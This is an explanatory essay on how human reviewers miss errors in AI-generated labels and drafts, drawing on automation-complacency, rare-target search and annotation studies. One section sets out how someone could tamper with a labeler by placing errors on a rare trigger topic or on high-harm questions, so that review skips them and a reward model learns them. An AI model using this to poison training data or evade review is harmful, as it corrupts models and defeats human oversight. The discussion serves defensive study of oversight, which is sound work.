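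A company that records how reviewers scroll can identify some who didn't read an answer, but it can't confirm that the others did. A reviewer may look at "add two tablespoons of salt" in a bread recipe without taking it in, because they are still deciding what comment to write on the previous pair.

Trust can affect what people pay attention to, and it changes with experience. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. The participants' trust fell when the plant developed a fault and then gradually recovered. A label reviewer might likewise read closely for a while after catching an error, then relax if the next fifty labels are right.

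This leads some researchers to expect a "first-failure effect", in which people handle a machine's first failure worst because they have never seen it fail. The students' results above show little sign that the first failure taught anyone to check faster. Students with the aid took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the first case it missed and 26.0 seconds to notice the last. They took twice as long as the students without the aid on the first case, a statistically significant difference, but there was no significant difference on the last. The gap closed mainly because the students without the aid slowed down from 14.1 seconds to 23.9, as people usually do over two hours of this task.

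A first failure may well catch people off guard, but we shouldn't count on it to keep them alert afterwards. In the engine-monitor experiment, the automation failed repeatedly, yet people missed two-thirds of the failures when its reliability was constant. In a more recent study, annotators checked no more carefully after seeing three early AI errors.

People's reported trust is also a limited guide to what they will miss. Bailey found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored it less well. But the more reliable systems produced both higher trust and worse monitoring, so trust may not have caused all of the difference. Merritt and colleagues note that a heavy workload can lead someone to monitor a machine less even if they don't trust it much.

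Merritt and colleagues tried to measure complacent tendencies by giving 475 people an online questionnaire. One set of questions asked about using automation to reduce workload, and another asked about the importance of monitoring it. They then described situations involving automation and asked people how often they would check it. Only the monitoring questions were significantly related to the answers. People who valued monitoring more tended to be less complacent, with a correlation of −0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Both measures were self-reported, so the result doesn't show how often people actually check.

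In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students with the aid took twice as long as those without it to notice the first case the aid missed, but the two groups reported about the same attentiveness, boredom and effort. Asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

### Is checking less always a mistake?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. They wrote in 2000 that calling behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article about accident investigations). Someone with three tasks can't watch everything at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. On this view, people are complacent only if they check less often than they should, given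 how often the machine fails and how serious the failures are.

The objection is a good one and applies to most of the experiments above. A detection rate of 33% is a poor result for the engine system, but participants who looked at the gauges more might have steered worse, so we can't tell from that rate whether they would have done better overall.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one task is automated. The best strategy was the same whether or not the automation was reliable. The researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that people using constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently. This suggests that some of the complacency in these experiments was a real mistake, if the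 model's measure of efficiency is reasonable. Lower efficiency doesn't by itself show whether people looked too rarely or at the wrong moments.

For a single label, we can work out when checking is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the label is wrong, C the cost of letting a wrong label through and V the cost of checking it. A reviewer who skips the check loses qC on average. One who checks pays V and, if they never miss an error, loses nothing more. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

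qC > V, or equivalently q > V/C.

Real reviewers catch only some errors. If they catch a proportion h, checking prevents an average loss of hqC, so the condition becomes hqC > V. Fixing an error also takes time, which makes catching it a little less valuable.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tests a version of this rule. An AI model drafted short financial briefs, Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them, and another AI model reviewed the drafts. The reviewer could look up the nine figures it needed, at a stated 3 minutes each, and its instructions counted each missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 600, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong.

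| Stated error rate | Average loss if nobody checks | Cost of a full check | What the AI reviewer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 minutes | 27 minutes | Checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews |
| 5% | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | Checked every line in 54% of reviews |
| 10% | 60 minutes | 27 minutes | Checked every line in all reviews |

The AI reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing, and it switched near the error rate at which the two were equally worthwhile. It rarely did partial checks, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

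In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no finished brief contained one. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the missed errors added 135 minutes. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected the error.

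This experiment tested one AI model whose instructions stated the costs, so it is not direct evidence about people. Unlike the participants in the cockpit studies, the AI reviewer registered the errors it looked at. The experiment does show that a reviewer can reason sensibly and still let many errors through because it misjudges how reliable the work is.

Lijo also calculates how long the best checker would look at each draft, assuming that each extra minute of looking is less useful than the last. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that has one, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with it if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checker would spend about 12 minutes on a draft when 10% of drafts are wrong, and less than one minute when 1% are.

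In this model, the final product has the same 0.85% error rate whether 10% or 1% of the drafts were wrong. Better drafts save the checker time but don't make the final product more accurate. So if label reviewers start to catch a smaller share of errors, that alone doesn't prove they have become careless. They may have correctly decided that the labeler needs less checking.

Human experiments can leave the same ambiguity. Lijo discusses a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those given GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26 minutes on average and were right 60% of the time, compared with 38 minutes and 84.5% for those without GPT-4. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have thought that avoiding a mistake in an experiment wasn't worth another ten minutes. Lijo suggests telling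 people the true error rate or changing the stakes to see which explanation is right.

Under this rule, if reading a pair takes 30 seconds and 1% of labels are wrong, a perfect check is worthwhile only when a missed error does more harm than losing 50 minutes of the reviewer's time. For a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, the threshold rises to about 71 minutes. A single bad label about a bread recipe, among thousands used to train a chatbot, probably does much less damage than that, so by this standard a reviewer who skims the recipe pairs isn't complacent.

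This reasoning only works if the reviewer knows the error rate, and they can only learn it by checking. Lijo calculates that a reviewer needs about 67 checks in a row that find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. That assumes the checks catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the reviewer needs about 95. A reviewer who started skimming because the labeler seemed reliable may have stopped gathering the evidence that would show if it wasn't.

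### When someone plants errors where they do most harm

The break-even rule can be badly wrong if someone has tampered with the labeler. Multiplying the average error rate by the average harm per error gives the expected loss only if errors are no more likely on items where they do more harm. Accidental errors may roughly meet this condition, but someone planting errors has every reason to put them where they do the most harm.

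Suppose a batch of 10,000 labels contains 100 errors, and 100 of the labeled questions are about medicine doses. A wrong label wastes 1,000 minutes on a medicine question and 10 minutes on any other. If the errors are spread at random, about one will fall on a medicine question, so the average error will waste about 20 minutes and leaving all 100 in place will waste about 2,000. Checking takes half a minute per label, or 5,000 minutes for the batch, so checking the whole batch isn't worthwhile under the rule.

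If someone arranges for all 100 errors to fall on the medicine questions, the loss is 100,000 minutes. The labeler is still 99% accurate, and the average time lost to an error, taken across all questions, is still about 20 minutes. The person applying the rule would therefore make the same decision, even though the loss is 50 times larger.

A more careful reviewer would apply the rule separately to each kind of question and check every medicine label, which would take only 50 minutes. This is a good policy even when all the errors are accidental, but it works only if the reviewer can tell which questions need checking, and nothing about a trigger such as "marmalade" suggests that they do. The labeler's error rate might be 1% overall and 100% on marmalade questions, and the reviewer would use the 1% figure to decide whether to check them.

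Someone who knows how the reviewers decide what to check can also exploit their decisions. If the reviewers skip recipes because recipe errors do little harm, an attacker is least likely to be caught planting errors there. And because a reward model can learn a repeated mistake, 100 corrupted labels that all push in the same direction may do far more than 100 times the damage of one.

### Does label review have competing tasks?

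If label review is a single task, the best comparison is the version of the engine experiment in which people caught nearly all the failures. If it involves competing tasks, the better comparison is the version in which they missed most of them, and we should worry more about complacency.

Label review seems at first to be a single task, because the screen shows one pair at a time and nothing else needs attention. A person flying the simulator had to keep steering while checking the gauges, but a label reviewer can spend an extra minute on a difficult answer without anything else going wrong.

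However, checking a label can take much more work than glancing at an engine gauge, because the reviewer may have to repeat much of what the labeler did, such as reading two long answers, doing a sum or looking up a fact. Bailey and Scerbo found that the difficulty of monitoring had an important effect on detection, although their participants were also flying an aircraft. The near-perfect detection in the single-task experiment may be partly due to how easy the gauges were to check.

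Pay and quotas can also draw a reviewer's attention away from the current pair. Under a quota of 200 pairs an hour, a reviewer who spends a minute on one pair uses up the time for more than two others. A reviewer paid per pair faces a similar choice even without a quota. The next pair then competes for attention much as steering did in the simulator, because the reviewer gets immediate credit for finishing it and usually none for catching an error in the current one.

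Some reviewers may also have to write a reason for each decision, score the answers for tone and safety, or fit the checking around another job. The air traffic experiment suggests that these duties need not all have the same effect. Scoring both answers for accuracy would make the reviewer read the material where an error might be, while filling in an unrelated form would take time away from that reading.

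A company could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same batch of AI labels, with planted errors, and paying one group by the hour and the other by the pair. If the group paid by the pair spent less time reading and caught fewer errors, competition for time would be the likely reason. Until someone runs this test, it seems safest to expect near-perfect detection only from reviewers who can check each label easily, have enough time and gain nothing by moving on. Many label reviewers probably don't work under those conditions.

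## Why are rare errors missed more often than common ones?

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even when no AI is involved. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays somewhat like the images airport baggage screeners examine. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays held one, and 30% when only 1% did.

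*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that earlier evidence that people overlook rare signals came from tasks in which the signals were brief, whereas a baggage image or a mammogram stays in view. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists many other searches that show the same effect, including searches for driving hazards and skin lesions.

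People are much worse at finding targets that are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analyzed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Of the game's 78 kinds of target, 30 were that rare.

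Detection followed the logarithm of frequency closely, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered players' detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The data came from an existing game, and some of its rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, the result matters for labels because it concerns how often each kind of target appears. If a labeler is wrong 1% of the time and makes 20 kinds of error equally often, each kind affects only 0.05% of labels. Reviewers might then catch most of the errors they see every day but often miss an invented quotation that appears once in 2,000 pairs.

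Experts also miss rare targets. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press report on a study by Karla Evans and colleagues, experts missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because their task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues pooled the research and found no reliable difference between experts and novices.

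### When to object and when to stop looking

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) proposed an explanation now known as the multiple-decision model, which treats a search as a series of small decisions. The searcher looks at one item and judges whether it resembles the target closely enough to report. If it does, the search ends. If it doesn't, they look at another item, and they continue until they find something or reach the quitting threshold, the point at which they give up and answer that there is no target.

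Rarity raises the criterion, so people dismiss some targets they look at, and it lowers the quitting threshold, so they never look at others. Wolfe and Van Wert found that the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but discriminability (d′) and the time people took to report a target did not.

Suppose the labeler wrongly picks an answer that contains ten factual claims, one of them false. A reviewer who checks every claim and objects to the false one 80% of the time catches 80% of such errors. If errors become rare, the reviewer might check only six of the claims and object to the false one 70% of the time when they check it. They would then catch only 42% of the errors (60% × 70%).

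Eye-tracking studies support the idea that people stop looking too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of the errors to incomplete searches. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes this explanation for moving displays, but label reviewers read static text.

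The evidence for a stricter criterion is stronger. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, rarity shifted the criterion by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while d′ changed by only 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The 1.80 figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and usable data were unavailable for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%, where a very accurate labeler's error rate would be.

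A stricter criterion for rare errors can be perfectly sensible. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, and let the evidence ratio be how many times likelier the reviewer's evidence would be if the label were wrong than if it were correct. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should object when

evidence ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

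If the two mistakes are equally bad, the ratio must exceed 1 when half the labels are wrong and 99 when 1% are wrong. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the reviewer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 2.6, would follow this rule by missing about 10% of wrong labels when half are wrong and about 68% when 1% are wrong. The false-alarm rate would fall from about 10% to 0.1%.

A reviewer could therefore miss two-thirds of the errors and still make as few mistakes as possible overall. But if a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a needless objection, the required ratio at 1% prevalence falls to 1, so the reviewer should object as readily as if half the labels were wrong.

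Someone who has heard that 99% of the labels are correct can demand strong evidence before calling one wrong, even on the first pair, so this effect doesn't require fatigue.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reported evidence against fatigue as the cause. The experimenters told people before each set of trials whether targets would be common or rare. Half began with the rarest targets and half ended with them, and the order made no systematic difference.

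### Did they miss it or press the wrong key?

Fleck and Mitroff mainly wanted to know whether people really fail to see rare targets. Twenty young adults searched pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and other objects for a tool, such as a hammer. Half of them had a key that let them reverse their previous answer after the next display appeared.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed before corrections, with key | Missed after corrections, with key |
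|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who had a key for correcting their answers initially missed about as many tools as those without it, then corrected many of their mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered "absent" too quickly, out of habit. People without the key slowed down after missing a rare tool even though nobody had told them they were wrong, which suggests that some of them knew they had made a mistake.

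The experiment had only ten people in each group and 20 tools per person in the rarest condition. Even after corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but with so few people it could still be real.

The correction key was also less effective for harder searches. In 2009, Van Wert and colleagues used realistic X-ray images of luggage and found that the low-prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their answers (their work is included in Caruso and colleagues' analysis). Fleck and Mitroff discuss an earlier experiment in which the miss rate stayed fairly high even though researchers penalized people for answering too fast. A hammer among pieces of fruit is obvious once someone looks at it, but people may look straight at part of a weapon in a crowded bag and still not recognize it.

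Reviewers probably miss some label errors because they respond too quickly and others because they never see them. A reviewer might click "accept" and realize a moment later that the answer recommended bleach for a wool jumper. An undo button would help with that error, but not with a wrong medicine dose in a paragraph the reviewer never read. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responses explain many misses in radiology, where experts typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Participants in their experiment spent less than three seconds on each display. A reviewer who spends half a minute on each pair is closer to the radiologists than to those participants.

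### When rarity makes people less strict

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as its members become rare. In a 2018 study, Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging in color from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range gradually fell from 50% to 6%, people called more of the in-between dots blue.

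Levari and colleagues found the same thing when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical. Judging the proposals is the closest to label review, because acceptable and unethical proposals aren't sharply divided, and often neither are the better and worse of two answers. A reviewer who rarely sees a clear mistake might start objecting to picks that are only slightly doubtful, and would then catch more of the subtle errors but raise more false alarms.

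Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) argued in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the direction of the effect depends on feedback. They repeated the dot task but cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% in a single step. People became stricter about calling a dot blue when they were told after every answer whether they were right, and more lenient when they got no feedback. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same in both cases.

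For example, suppose someone recognizes 90% of blue dots and wrongly calls 10% of the other dots blue.

| In 100 dots | 50 blue dots | 10 blue dots |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots missed | 5 | 1 |
| Other dots called blue | 5 | 9 |
| Total "blue" answers | 50 | 18 |

With feedback, the person sees that nearly all their mistakes now come from saying "blue" too often, so they say it less. Without feedback, they know only that they used to answer "blue" half the time and now rarely do, so they may suspect they have become too strict and try to say it more often.

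Feedback also affected later judgments. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. People who had received feedback also missed some of the clearest examples when targets were rare. A stricter criterion should mostly affect borderline cases, so Lyu and colleagues suggested that people were also answering too quickly, as the multiple-decision model would predict.

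*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference presentation, tested the role of feedback in visual search. People looked for a letter T among letter Ls, with targets in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who got feedback after each answer missed more targets when targets were rare. A separate group of 98 people, who got no feedback, showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms when targets were rare. Even at 20%, targets were much more common than a good labeler's errors.

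Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer was associated with a larger shift toward strictness. They estimated the difference at about 0.97 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be anything from trivial to very large. Summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, although all six estimates came from one publication.

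In several more realistic tasks, removing feedback got rid of the low-prevalence effect without making people more lenient than usual. Caruso and colleagues describe this pattern in studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells, and Lyu and colleagues describe it among fingerprint examiners. So removing feedback doesn't reliably make people widen a category.

Feedback may matter mostly because it shows people how rare targets are. Fleck and Mitroff told people the prevalence in advance and gave no feedback, and people still missed rare targets more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) also attributes the benefit of inserting known targets to a change in how common people think targets are.

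If a company tells reviewers that its labeler is 99% accurate, they know that errors are rare even without feedback. The lack of feedback may therefore not keep them from becoming too strict, and they may behave more like the people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment than like those who judged colored dots without feedback.

### Labeling rare cancer cells

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in people who label data for training AI models. Participants decided which images of white blood cells showed blasts, a cancerous type. They had no AI label to accept or reject, so the results reflect rarity rather than trust in a machine.

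The researchers first reanalyzed two experiments with students. In one, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts. They knew the percentage before each block but got no feedback during the main task. Their miss rate was highest when blasts were rarest, and their false-alarm rate was highest when blasts were most common. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because the blocks came in random order.

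The other experiment, with 57 students, used more extreme percentages of blasts. After two blocks in which half the cells were blasts, one group moved to blocks with 10% blasts and another to blocks with 90%. In the 10% blocks, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. In every contest, two-thirds of the images stood in for unlabeled production data, and 20% of those showed blasts. The other third had known answers, and people received feedback and were ranked on these images.

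The researchers made blasts either 20% of the feedback images, the same share as in the production images, or 50%. Some people answered yes or no to whether a cell was a blast, while others used a slider to give the probability that it was. Each person took part in only one of the four combinations.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, people missed around 35% to 40% of the blasts in the production images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback images, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The production images were equally difficult and contained the same share of blasts in both conditions. People apparently based their expectations of how common blasts were on the feedback images and applied them to the production images.

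A label reviewer could respond the same way to a stream of planted errors. But if only 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, raising the hit rate by 10 percentage points catches one more error, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point leads the reviewer to object to about ten more correct labels.

Asking for probabilities helped once the researchers combined several people's answers. They took nine judgments of each cell at random, averaged them, and called the cell a blast if the average was above 50%. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blasts, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts, while the combined probabilities missed far fewer. Someone who gives a cell a 45% chance of being a blast would have to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, so the average would lose the information that they nearly said "yes".

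Even so, people's probabilities were often systematically wrong. The researchers corrected them with the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β,

where p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. The value of α spreads judgments out or pulls them together, and β shifts them all up or down. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1, a probability of 35% becomes about 59%, which is enough to change the label from "not a blast" to "blast". The researchers estimated α and β from the images with known answers.

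When blasts were rare in the feedback, correcting each person's judgments separately raised individual misses to about 58%, and combining the corrected judgments still left about 55% of the blasts undetected. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had judged too few images with known answers for a stable correction. Another likely reason is that an unsure person's best estimate of the chance that an image shows a blast should be close to 20%, the overall share of blasts, which is well below the 50% cutoff.

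Averaging nine cautious estimates gives another cautious estimate, even though nine people together have more evidence than any one of them. In one example, about 75% of the cells given an average probability of 29% to 43% of being blasts were blasts. When the researchers applied a second correction to the averages, the share of missed blasts fell to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. This was the largest improvement in the experiment, and it didn't require people to look at the images differently.

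The researchers also trained image-recognition models on the different sets of labels. Models trained on the combined yes-or-no answers missed 24% of the blasts in new images, slightly fewer than the 28% that the labels missed. These models therefore reproduced much, but not all, of the labelers' bias against reporting blasts. When blasts were rare in the feedback, models trained on the twice-corrected probabilities missed the fewest.

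The same correction might work for label review if reviewers gave the probability that each AI label is wrong. But estimating the formula would require enough known errors, and they would have to resemble the real ones. The experiment used one kind of image and a prevalence of 20%, so the 9% figure may not apply to reviewers who look for many kinds of error at a prevalence of 1%.

### Why adding reviewers can backfire

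Companies often have several people label the same item and accept the majority answer, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Epping and colleagues explain why this fails when individuals miss more than half the targets. If each reviewer has a probability h of catching an error and they work independently, the probability that at least two out of three catch it is

h³ + 3h²(1 − h).

This is greater than h only when h is above 50%.

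| One reviewer catches | Majority of three catches | Majority of seven catches |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

When most people miss an error, a larger group is more likely to accept the wrong label by majority vote. In the student experiment with 10% blasts, the majority missed more blasts as the group grew from one person to seven. The formula suggests only a small increase, because the average student was only slightly more likely to miss a blast than to catch it.

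Real errors also vary in difficulty, and a majority vote can help the same reviewers catch easy errors but make them miss hard ones more often. If nine in ten people notice that bleach damages wool but only two in ten notice a wrong medicine dose, a majority vote of three reviewers would catch the bleach error about 97% of the time and the dose error about 10% of the time. The average catch rate across the two errors would hardly change, but the vote would catch the dose error only about half as often as a single reviewer would.

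Rarity makes this worse because reviewers who all know that the labeler is 99% accurate may all dismiss the same doubtful cases. Having people search together isn't a dependable solution either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that pairs of searchers did not find more rare targets in a series of attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect.

Instead of requiring a majority, a company can send a label to a further reviewer if even one reviewer objects. If three independent reviewers each catch 40% of errors, at least one will object to about 78% of the wrong labels. If each also objects to 2% of correct labels, then in a batch of 1,000 labels with ten errors, about 58 of the 990 correct labels would be flagged too. The further reviewer would check about 66 labels in total and catch about eight errors, provided they recognize them.

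## What happens when people review AI-made labels and drafts?

In the studies so far, most people were watching radar screens, gauges or X-rays, and few had an AI's answer to accept or change. In a handful of recent experiments, people checked figures, tags, letters and computer code that an AI had produced, or that they believed it had produced. The AI was wrong far more often than one time in a hundred, so these experiments don't measure how often people catch rare errors. They show which errors people notice and how much people shift their own answers toward the AI's.

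### Checking emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly read from it, such as 533 tonnes for one company's indirect emissions in 2020, and the worker marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, imitating errors that language models had made in earlier work. Experts had already established the right values, so the researchers could score every answer.

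Workers caught 82% of the errors in which the value had a wrong digit, and about 77% of those in which the value was in the table but belonged to a different year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors they could notice only by applying the rules about which figures count, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. A summary of these rules appeared on every screen.

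Workers did even worse on one correct value, which 79% of them rejected. To accept it, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. On the hardest tables, workers couldn't tell right values from wrong ones, so the problem wasn't simply that they accepted the AI's output too readily. Being more suspicious would have helped them with one table and hurt them with the other.

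Errors in preference labels probably differ in the same way. A reviewer might easily notice that an answer gives the wrong year for an event described in the question, but accept a pick that breaks a labeling rule they have forgotten or aren't sure how to apply.

Workers didn't slow down for wrong values, either. They spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong value and 55 seconds on screens with a correct one. Those who took longest over the whole task missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct values.

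### Effort, money and attitudes

Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values than the others, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, as we would expect from a stricter criterion for rejecting a value. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics found no effect on accuracy. Four of the seven scored values were wrong, so the additional misses and the avoided false alarms roughly balanced.

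They wouldn't balance in a batch with few errors. The reviewer from the earlier example catches 7 of 10 wrong labels and objects to 20 correct ones, which makes 23 mistakes. If having to explain each objection led them to catch 6 errors and object to 15 correct labels, they would make 19 mistakes. Their accuracy would improve, but they would miss one more of the AI's errors. Overturning a preference label usually takes a single click, so this problem arises mainly when a company also asks for a written reason. Beck and colleagues recommend having some people judge the AI's answers and others correct the rejected ones.

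Some workers could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. A bonus also can't help someone apply a rule they don't understand. The result is less informative about reviewers who earn more by working faster, because nobody in this experiment could increase their pay by skimming.

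About a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Workers who viewed AI favorably missed more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The more skeptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else may explain the link. For instance, people who tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire might score as favorable to AI and also accept more of its answers. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favored AI, which is discouraging if they resemble the people a company would normally hire.

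### Three early errors made no difference

The AI's first three values were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to misses, false alarms or accuracy on the next seven values, although Beck and colleagues had expected the first impression to affect how people handled them.

This counts against the idea that people come to trust or distrust a labeler after a few examples, but it is weaker evidence about trust that develops slowly. The ten tables took about nine minutes on average, while the effect of steady reliability in the engine-monitor experiment took about 20 minutes to appear. Everyone also saw four errors among the last seven values, so workers who began with three correct ones soon had reasons to doubt the AI. The software didn't record the order of those seven tables, so the researchers couldn't check whether the first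 impression faded after a table or two.

The experiment also had no group that read the tables without the AI's values. Some of the workers who accepted a wrong value might have chosen it without seeing the AI's answer.

### Labels without a single right answer

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did include such a group. They had 410 people tag excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. Most people tagged 20 excerpts, which took about 35 minutes on average. The New York excerpts had 20 possible tags, and reasonable people often disagreed about which ones applied.

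Some people tagged excerpts without help. Others saw tags suggested by the language model GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list that named AI as the source, or highlighted choices on the form. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

| New York excerpts | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
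| GPT-4's tags that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's tags that a majority chose. Unanimous agreement was most common when the tags were already highlighted. Suggestions from another model, Llama, also increased agreement, but by less.

People didn't work faster with suggestions, perhaps partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful each set was. But they reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. Their failure rate on basic comprehension questions was about 12% and didn't change significantly, so they hadn't stopped reading altogether.

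The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Without help, people tagged only 4 of the 200 New York excerpts as describing someone who based vaccine decisions on data, but they tagged 19 when they could see GPT-4's list.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human tags as an answer key for grading the models. They calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's tags that were right with the share of the right tags that it found. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against the tags people had chosen without help and 0.79 against those they had chosen after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. Spot-checks with the model's label in view, as in the DOCKET project, can raise a model's score in the same way.

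Showing every reviewer the same suggestion also makes a majority vote less reliable, because the reviewers no longer judge independently. If five reviewers accept a tag, each may have reached that judgment separately, or all five may have accepted it because the suggestion seemed plausible.

The shift toward GPT-4's tags doesn't prove that people were deferring to it. Someone choosing from 20 tags can easily overlook one that fits, then recognize it when GPT-4 suggests it. The suggestions may have corrected some omissions and introduced some mistakes.

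*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a small exercise in which a physician on the research team graded the importance of 24 facts from medical consultations without seeing an AI's grades. The physician agreed with the AI on 9 of them. After seeing the AI's grades and reasoning for the other 15, the physician changed 5 to match, which raised agreement to 14. One of the 5 was a cough, which seemed minor until the physician considered it together with signs of a possible blood clot. The researchers attribute the changes to context the physician had missed in a fast first reading. A reader who saw only the final agreement rate couldn't tell whether the physician had recognized missed context or deferred to the AI.

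### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Researchers can get around this problem by deliberately including errors in the suggestions they show people. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, a summary of the study, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts, 4 of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians edited out the errors before "sending" the replies in the simulation.

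Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. The physicians had the relevant training, and more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, so lack of medical knowledge and extreme rarity are both unlikely explanations. But an error counted as missed even if a physician noticed it and made an inadequate change. Reviewers in the EduPanel study also noticed errors without reliably acting on them.

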